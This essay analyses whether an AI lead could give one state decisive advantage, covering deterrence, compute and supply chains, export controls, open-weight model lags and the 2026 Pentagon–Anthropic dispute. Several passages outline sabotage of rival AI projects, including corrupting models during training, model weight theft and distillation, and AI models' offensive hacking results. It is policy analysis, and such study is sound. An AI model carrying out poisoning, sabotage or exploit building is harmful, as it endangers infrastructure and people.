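A country might have less warning of a rival's better intelligence than of its new hardware. Winter-Levy observes that other countries would notice a missile shield or an ocean full of sensors, but might not notice that the United States had become much better at processing data it already collects. They might then leave their launchers where they are and keep talking on compromised networks. In this respect, the argument about communications is stronger than the argument about AI-made weapons.

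### Dispersal, couriers, deception and alliances

B does not need to match A's AI to make a first strike harder. It can spread its launchers out, hide them under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and build more of them. In the table, doubling the launchers from 100 to 200 at the same accuracy cuts A's chance of complete success from 90 to 82 per cent. Decoys can have a larger effect. If B hides 100 real launchers among 900 convincing fakes, and A has enough warheads for half of the 1,000, about 50 real launchers will survive.

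Couriers defeat interception, but they are slow. Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan had no telephone or internet connection, and the CIA found it by tracing the courier who served him. A foreign ministry can send its most sensitive instructions by hand and accept a delay of a day or two, but a nuclear commander with less than 30 minutes can't wait for a courier. The letters aboard British submarines solve this problem by delivering the order before it is needed, so there is nothing to intercept during an attack.

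AI may help deception as much as it helps detection. Lalwani cites Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, who thinks AI could help a defender plan deceptions that cancel out an attacker's better surveillance. B can feed false signals to A's sensors, or behave differently in peacetime than it would in war, so that A's models learn the wrong patterns. In a crisis, B could also attack A's satellites and move its launchers while A cannot see them.

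Alliances make the problem harder for A. If A believes that an ally would retaliate on B's behalf, an ally with another 100 launchers has the same effect on A's odds as doubling B's own. The usual weakness of such promises is that A may not believe them, because the ally would invite an attack on itself by retaliating. Allies can also share sensors, warnings and repaired software, which is useful to countries without nuclear weapons.

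All of these responses carry risks. Fast-moving missile trucks have more accidents. If a government gives junior officers authority to launch because it fears for its command network, more people can start a nuclear war by mistake. The government might also let machines react faster than people can check them. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more a state trusts its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to integrate AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. A country that leads in AI might therefore make the world considerably more dangerous by appearing to seek dominance, even if it never achieves it.

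### Deterrence by sabotage

B could also try to stop A from getting so far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a great power would sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, a rival's project to build an AI that could overpower it, and that fear of sabotage would discourage every side from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating measures of this kind, from cyberattacks and corrupting a model during training to destroying data centres or the factories and suppliers that make AI chips. The threat alone might lead governments to avoid provocative projects.

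*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that AI projects are currently easy targets. Data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and the best chips depend on a few suppliers.

The first dispute is over where the red line lies. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but that AI progress has no equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a project in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human involvement. They add that deterrence can work with vague lines. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

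Even a clear line is useless if nobody can see a rival cross it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this difficulty is larger than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The second reply is correct but does not help a government deciding whether to attack a data centre on doubtful evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend inspections and other ways for each side to monitor the other, but these require some of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to produce.

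Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different problem, which is that B's threat of sabotage may not deter A even if the sabotage would probably succeed. Suppose success would be worth 100 units to A, and B has an 80 per cent chance of sabotaging the project. Leaving aside the money spent, A gets nothing whether it gives up voluntarily or goes ahead and is sabotaged. Going ahead therefore has an expected value of 20 units, so the threat fails to deter A. It works only if A loses more than 25 units from sabotage on top of the lost project, because an 80 per cent chance of losing 25 cancels out the 20.

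Hendrycks and Khoja argue that A would face more serious consequences than this. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would know its intentions and could take harsher steps. They also say MAIM is useful even if it only slows A down or pushes it towards less risky research. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the claim from preventing a bid for dominance to delaying one. They admit that without cooperative measures, a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

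Sabotage would be less effective against the analysis of communications than against a future superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop projects that have not yet succeeded, but the models that translate and sort intercepts already exist, and an agency can keep copies of the weights in many places. Destroying one training centre would not remove that ability, so B would have to repeatedly attack the agency's computers that run the models. Pimpale similarly argues that once the lead is large enough, the leader has already trained the systems it needs.

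### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It used two against Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test its first until August 1949. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air until the blockade ended in May 1949. It also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although they could not carry atomic bombs.

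Winter-Levy attributes this restraint to the attitudes of American leaders, who did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, did not want another war and did not want to look like the aggressor. Their nuclear monopoly also gave them limited military options. In mid-1948 the United States had about 50 bombs, none of them assembled. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have advanced into Western Europe.

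It is hard to tell how much the United States held back because it thought an attack was wrong, and how much because it expected a long and terrible war. A future leader that could disarm its rivals completely in an afternoon would face a stronger temptation. But the American nuclear monopoly is good evidence against the common assumption that a country with a unique and terrifying technology will automatically get its way. The Soviet Union did not give up Eastern Europe, and in Berlin it risked a confrontation with the world's only nuclear power.

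### When a narrow lead would be enough

How much time rivals have depends on how AI develops. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, compares three patterns. AI capabilities might improve gradually as a country adds resources, jump abruptly once it passes some threshold, or be "spiky", with extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity.

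Pruet and colleagues use these patterns to ask when a weaker country would attack. If a rival's AI lead will harm it only a little, attacking makes no sense. If the lead will suddenly become decisive, attacking may look less harmful than waiting. Suppose the weaker country expects to lose 10 units if AI improves gradually, 80 if it jumps, and 40 if it successfully attacks the leader's AI. It should then attack if it thinks the chance of a jump is above about 43 per cent, even though the jump might never come. Pruet and colleagues therefore think a country is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond.

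Planning is one area where they expect abrupt change. A plan can look good for several moves before it turns out to be a trap. If the trap closes on the seventh move, a planner who can reliably look only six moves ahead will walk into it, so looking one move further can make a large difference. But each additional move multiplies the work. With ten options per move, looking seven moves ahead means considering ten million sequences, and looking eight ahead means a hundred million. Good planners skip most of these sequences, but they can do this safely only if they understand the opponent. A leader that wants to anticipate every countermove also has to know which options the opponent has, and a government under threat will try to hide some of them.

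A lead in science might matter more than a lead in planning. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on underwater sensors ten times faster. The next decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, and submarines designed today would have to survive against sensors their builders never expected. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the paper cites disagreement over whether AI speeds up science much at all. If AI did speed up research tenfold, a lead of a year or two could be as useful as one or two decades of ordinary research, if the leader could also build and deploy its discoveries in that time.

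The same paper raises the possibility that AI could bypass both encryption and couriers. A good enough AI might work out roughly what ministers said in a private meeting from their government's past behaviour and public information, even if nobody spied on the meeting or leaked it. Rivals could not prevent this by staying off the telephone. They could make themselves less predictable, but that is difficult for a bureaucracy. In any case, A could not tell a good guess from a bad one until later events showed whether it was right.

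Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints a Foreign Affairs essay in which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman sort AI futures into eight worlds using three either-or questions. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off with uneven abilities, whether rivals will find it easy or hard to catch up, and whether or not China is racing for the lead. They write that if superintelligence is possible, a narrow lead could be decisive, especially if catching up is hard. If catching up is easy, the leader has only a short time to block others or strengthen its own defences. If AI levels off, they expect lower stakes, and putting the technology to use matters more than reaching the next breakthrough first.

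In Sullivan and Feldman's framework, reading communications with today's kind of AI belongs mostly to the worlds where AI levels off. For a narrow lead to be decisive, the AI would also have to design new weapons quickly, and rivals would have to fail to respond before the leader built them. Sullivan and Feldman doubt that rivals would stay passive for long. Even in the world most favourable to the United States, where it reaches superintelligence alone and catching up is hard, they expect China to start racing almost immediately.

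## Whether one state or company can keep the lead

Premise 5 is that one actor can keep the capability to itself. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, yet Chinese developers give away models that match the best American products from a few months earlier. Whether a lead can last depends on which ingredients of AI a rival can copy and which it has to build or buy.

### Compute, capital and researchers

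Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research institute, reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, with the remaining 18 per cent or so in other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects only modest change by 2031, with about 15 per cent for China, 5 per cent for Europe and 11 per cent for other countries. That would leave the United States with about 69 per cent.

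No single company has a comparable share. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. They compete with each other and rent many of their chips to customers. Companies may also build data centres abroad, so the compute they own is not always in their home country.

The American lead of about seven to one matters less for reading communications than for training new models. By the earlier cost estimate, many governments could afford to read intercepts, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. A country with few chips could therefore read a great many intercepts, but might need a model trained by someone else.

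The gap in private money is even wider. *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford University's AI Index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. King's College London puts the ratio at about 12 to one, perhaps because it uses an earlier year. King's College also describes a Chinese state-guided fund of about $138 billion for AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, which private investment figures exclude. Chinese companies also have less revenue to reinvest. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

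Researchers are more evenly spread. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among roughly the top fifth, 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China, but 47 per cent had earned their first degree in China and only 18 per cent in the United States. These figures are old for a fast-moving field, but they show how much the American lead has depended on people who could have worked elsewhere. Clancy and Naugle note that a country can train its own specialists, but only slowly and at high cost.

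### The supply chain, layer by layer

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used data available in July 2026 to compare how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equally sized suppliers score 4 × 25², or 2,500. American regulators treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score.

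| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equal suppliers with the same score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one company) | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
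| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

The companies that build AI models are much less concentrated than the suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, chip packaging and lithography machines. High-bandwidth memory is fast memory stacked beside the processor. Packaging joins the two into a working AI chip, and lithography machines print the circuits.

The tightest bottlenecks in the AI chip supply chain are in different countries. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, two of the three memory makers are South Korean, and China produces nearly all the gallium. Neither the United States nor China can make the best AI chips alone, so a state can more easily deny a rival something it needs than secure the whole chain for itself.

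China has already used its position in gallium, requiring export licences in 2023 and banning sales to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing the supply, because a higher price would barely matter. A chip factory without gallium might have to stop, but if gallium made up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip less than 1 per cent more expensive.

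Many of these monopolies could be broken because they come from investment rather than geology. China has only 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of its cobalt. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina, which contains gallium, but recover almost none of the gallium. They could add equipment to recover it without opening a mine. Chinese producers could then cut their prices, however, and Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all gave up gallium production when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. A government could guarantee to buy a new plant's output, but building replacements would still take years.

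Akimitsu also counted frontier models by the country of the organisation that produced them. The index based on these counts rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models from part of the year. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American organisations 68, which gives an index of just over 4,000. Two countries dominated the field even at that lower figure, though the counts don't measure model quality.

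### Export controls on chips

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and the machines needed to make them. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, depends on a Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, that cannot buy the best lithography machines. Epoch AI expects SMIC to fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC until at least 2030. To fit in more transistors, Huawei can use larger pieces of silicon or join more of them together, but larger pieces are more likely to contain defects and complicated packages are more likely to fail.

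Memory is currently the tighter limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia, the leading American designer, to produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much compute. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, that figure could stay around 1 per cent through 2028.

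Smuggling makes the controls less effective. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Epoch AI's other figures imply that China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million. Even the highest smuggling estimate would give China about 2.8 million, or a sixth of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI (2026) counts worldwide.

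The American government can also loosen the controls itself. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200 to China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, who wants the controls to remain, calls it the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export there. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March 2026, according to IFP, an American think tank, then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. It planned to resume later that month. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so those chips alone would add roughly a fifth to China's legal supply at the end of 2025. Both governments thus affect the size of the gap, and neither has consistently tried to make it as large as possible.

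### How a rival catches up

Followers catch up most easily by reading published papers and hiring engineers from the leaders, because they can then skip the failed experiments behind a new method. Leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, but even a product announcement helps competitors, who learn from it that a problem can be solved.

Stealing a model is a faster way to catch up. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes one byte, the file is one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in a little over two hours. The thief would still need chips to run the model on a large scale, and the model would start to become outdated immediately unless the thief could improve it or steal the next one.

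A rival can also train on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation. The rival sends the leader's model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000. The leader can block suspicious accounts or keep its best model private, but it then loses the income from selling access to that model.

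Distillation has limits, because a rival can copy only the abilities it can get the original model to display. British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs programs in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 set a new record for open-weight models on hacking tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. This is plausible, because American companies block many hacking requests, which makes their models' hacking abilities harder to copy.

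When a developer releases a model's weights, followers don't need to steal or distill the model. Followers can also sometimes get similar results with much less compute. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 needed less than a tenth as much training compute, though it labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. A shortage of chips therefore handicaps a follower less than the leader's spending might suggest, but it still limits how many models the follower can try and how many people can use the result.

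### The measured lags

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the same index, since January. In October 2025 it had estimated a gap of three months. Converting points into months is inexact, since OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by about eight points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from beginner exercises to expert problems. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.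 AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The simulated network had no defenders, so these results do not show how well the models would do against a foreign ministry. AISI also warns that the results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Because the tests differ, this is weak evidence that the gap has widened since July.

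A lag of four months means that followers' best model matches a leading model that is already four months old. Matching today's best model could take them more or less time than that. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the distinction with another index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51. That matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to reach that score. This distinction is why AISI could report a short lag while CAISI, its American counterpart, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

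The published lags also exclude unreleased models. If a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, a published lag of four months means an actual lag of seven. These tests also do not cover the work of an intelligence agency, such as finding one important message among a billion or following a conversation in a rare dialect.

For some purposes, a model several months behind may be good enough. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The existence of a better American model that could have done this sooner does not protect a defender whose browser is vulnerable.

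### What a four-month lead is worth

The size of the advantage from a four-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every *T* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power of *L*/*T*. For a four-month lead, that factor is four if capability doubles every two months, two if it doubles every four months, and about 1.26 if it doubles once a year.

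Capability here has to be a quantity that can double, such as the length of task a model can complete. In the earlier triage example, suppose a model twice as capable raised half as many false alarms. About one in 500 of the leader's flagged messages would be important, compared with one in 1,000 of the follower's. That would save the leader a lot of work, but both countries could still find the important messages.

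The case for a lasting lead depends on AI speeding up AI research, so that a four-month lead represents more and more progress. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the research gets harder. If each doubling of capability makes researchers twice as fast but the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much work, the next doubling takes 25 per cent less time. If researchers become only 1.5 times as fast and the next doubling requires twice as much work, it takes a third longer, and progress slows.

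Suppose the leader's first doubling takes 12 months, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and a follower completes each doubling four months after the leader.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 times |
| 21 | 8 | 3.6 | 2.2 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 4.5 | 3.6 times |
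| 23.25 | 32 | 5.3 | 6 times |

The leader's advantage grows quickly even though the follower is never more than four months behind. This pattern cannot continue, because it would require infinitely many doublings before month 24. If the leader runs out of chips, electricity or new ideas when its capability reaches 32, the follower reaches the same level four months later. The leader would have been at least twice as capable for about six and a half months. To make that lead permanent, it would have to use those months to stop the follower, for example by disabling its data centres or cutting off its chips.

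The limited supply of chips is also likely to slow the acceleration. Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and programming and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 55 per cent as long as before. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take half as long as before, unless the company also got more compute or learned to use fewer experiments.

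So far there is little public evidence of a self-sustaining loop in which the leaders' models rapidly speed up their own research. Such a loop would probably widen the gap, but Epoch AI's general estimate moved only from three months to four. The leading companies have also relied on rapidly growing supplies of chips and money. According to Epoch AI, they still use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so they can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share. Once they use most of it, growing at that speed would require the world to build chips and data centres faster, and annual spending is already approaching $1 trillion. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

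This evidence does not rule out a future loop. Followers might keep up because they use AI in their research too, and a company whose private models had started to improve rapidly might not announce it. But the figures suggest that AI research is still limited by the supply of chips, electricity and money.

### Whether one economy could outgrow the rest

A related argument is that a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. If AI and robots did most of its work, its economy might grow so fast that every other country's became insignificant by comparison.

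Suppose the leader has 25 per cent of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while all other countries grow by 3 per cent. It would have half of world output in about five years and 90 per cent in about 14. If the other countries also reached 30 per cent growth, but one year after the leader, the leader's share would rise to about 30 per cent and stay there. If they reached it four months after the leader, its share would rise only to between 26 and 27 per cent.

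The leader can therefore outgrow everyone only if others cannot match its growth rate for many years. The chip supply chain could help it hold them back, but other countries also control materials and machines it needs. They could refuse to sell them or demand a share of the gains. If growth kept accelerating, as in the earlier table, a head start would be worth more, at least until the leader ran into physical limits. Even a larger economy would not automatically give the leader control over rivals with nuclear weapons.

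### Widespread use and an uneven balance

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that spreading technologies such as steam power, electricity and computing through the whole economy adds more to a country's power than developing them first. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the larger industrial power by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries. In the 1980s Japan seemed likely to overtake the United States in electronics, but American businesses put computers to wider use. Ding attributes much of this success to education, because the more successful countries trained large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

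How widely a country uses AI could matter more than whether it has the best model. If country A's AI doubles the output of workers who use it, but only 10 per cent of workers do, total output rises by 10 per cent. If country B's weaker AI raises users' output by only 50 per cent, but 60 per cent of workers use it, total output rises by 30 per cent, three times as much as in A.

Dan Wang, a writer on China quoted by the Lowy Institute, draws a similar conclusion for policy. He calls himself a sceptic "only of the decisive strategic advantage" and wants the United States to build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and help businesses use AI. If it doesn't, he thinks China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

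Ding's cases developed over decades, but AI could spread faster because it is software and can help people learn to use it. His argument is also more relevant to economic power than to espionage. A signals intelligence agency can benefit from a better model even if no factory in the country uses one. It still has to get the model to its analysts, but that is a much smaller task than changing an economy.

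Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, expects the United States and China to lead in different areas. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article for Foreign Affairs, he predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies would keep the best models and most of the compute, while Chinese companies would sell cheaper, slightly weaker systems around the world and put AI into more machines, factories and infrastructure. He thinks the decision to sell H200 chips to China makes this outcome more likely. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an earlier article by Kahl and Mitre, likewise treated bringing AI into national security organisations and into the economy as separate contests from inventing it.

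The evidence on compute and capability lags fits this forecast better than it fits permanent leadership by one country. The forecast could still fail if an abrupt advance in one laboratory made the remaining gap much more important, or if war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. The gap in model quality may already be small for reading communications, since Kahl lists translating and summarising documents among the tasks on which the best American and Chinese models hardly differ. Both governments could therefore use AI to read the messages of the many countries that lack both the chips and the models to do the same in return.

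## Who controls the capability inside the leading state

The five premises treat the leading state as a single actor. But in the United States, private companies train the models, intelligence agencies hold the intercepts, and the president can direct the agencies and restrict the companies. In 2026 they argued publicly over who sets the terms.

| Who is in control | What they have | What they lack | How the argument changes |
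|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Weights, researchers, the power to turn customers away | Intercepts and the legal right to collect them | Premise 2 fails without a government's help, and the company could supply several states |
| The executive (a president or cabinet) | Authority over agencies, exports and purchases | Staff who can train a frontier model | The gains go to whoever is in office |
| An intelligence agency | Intercepts, secure computers, linguists | Usually a frontier model of its own | The agency chooses what ministers learn |
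| A handful of people | Control of a model's training or instructions | Open support from the institutions above | Superiority over other countries can become power over their own |

Whether knowing the content yields large gains (premise 3) depends on who knows it. Suppose an intercepted message reveals that a foreign government is about to approve a large mine and that its foreign minister took a bribe for the approval. A trade minister could use this in negotiations, which might benefit the whole country. A company's chief executive could buy shares in the mine. A few officials who kept the message to themselves could blackmail the foreign minister.

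### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the terms for military use permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. Neither Anthropic nor the military objected to using Claude on foreigners' communications.

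In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon held that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this view for a think tank aligned with Trump. He thinks a company is free to decline the government's business, but that commanders face too much uncertainty if a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses.

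On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. Hegseth formalised the label on 3 March under two separate laws. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying the label, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

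Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, or see users' prompts. The ban on mass surveillance was therefore a contractual promise that Anthropic could neither enforce nor check. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. In practice, Anthropic controls only the next version, not the copy the Pentagon already has. Because a model can fall behind within months, this gives the company some leverage, but only if the customer wants to keep buying.

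The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the label under the first law, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the second law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that this law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also noted that the Pentagon needs new versions and can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

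On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the second label remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep complying with it. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

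The Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was close to moving its classified work elsewhere. Yet OpenAI's published terms look much like the ones the Pentagon had rejected. They forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

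The wording of the restrictions therefore does not fully explain why the Pentagon excluded one company and hired the other. The dispute may have been more about who would interpret them. Michael told the court that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it for permission whenever it wanted an exception. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal account on Windows on Theory, an OpenAI employee writes that his company's deal lets it run its own safety software and place its own engineers with the military, and that it will not work with the NSA for now. He also admits that the contract does not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners. Both companies' limits on surveillance thus protect Americans but not foreign ministries.

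### Access to Mythos and Fable

Anthropic and the American government have each restricted access to Anthropic's most capable models, for different reasons and with different people left out.

| Date in 2026 | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Offers Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations |
| 12 June | US government | Bars all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
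| 12 June | Anthropic | Disables both models for every customer in order to comply |
| 26 June | US government | Allows more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 |
| By 1 December | Anthropic | Offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted American public-sector security teams on a government cloud |

In April Anthropic chose which customers could use Mythos because of the model's hacking skills. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, citing Axios, reports that British intelligence had access through the UK's AI Security Institute. The NSA was also using Mythos, although it is part of the Pentagon, which was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools were a threat. An agency could evidently get the model even while its parent department was trying to drive out the supplier.

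The US government made the June decision. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the security concern. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other developers to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality. Such an order can also determine who can work on the next model, since many of the researchers are foreign.

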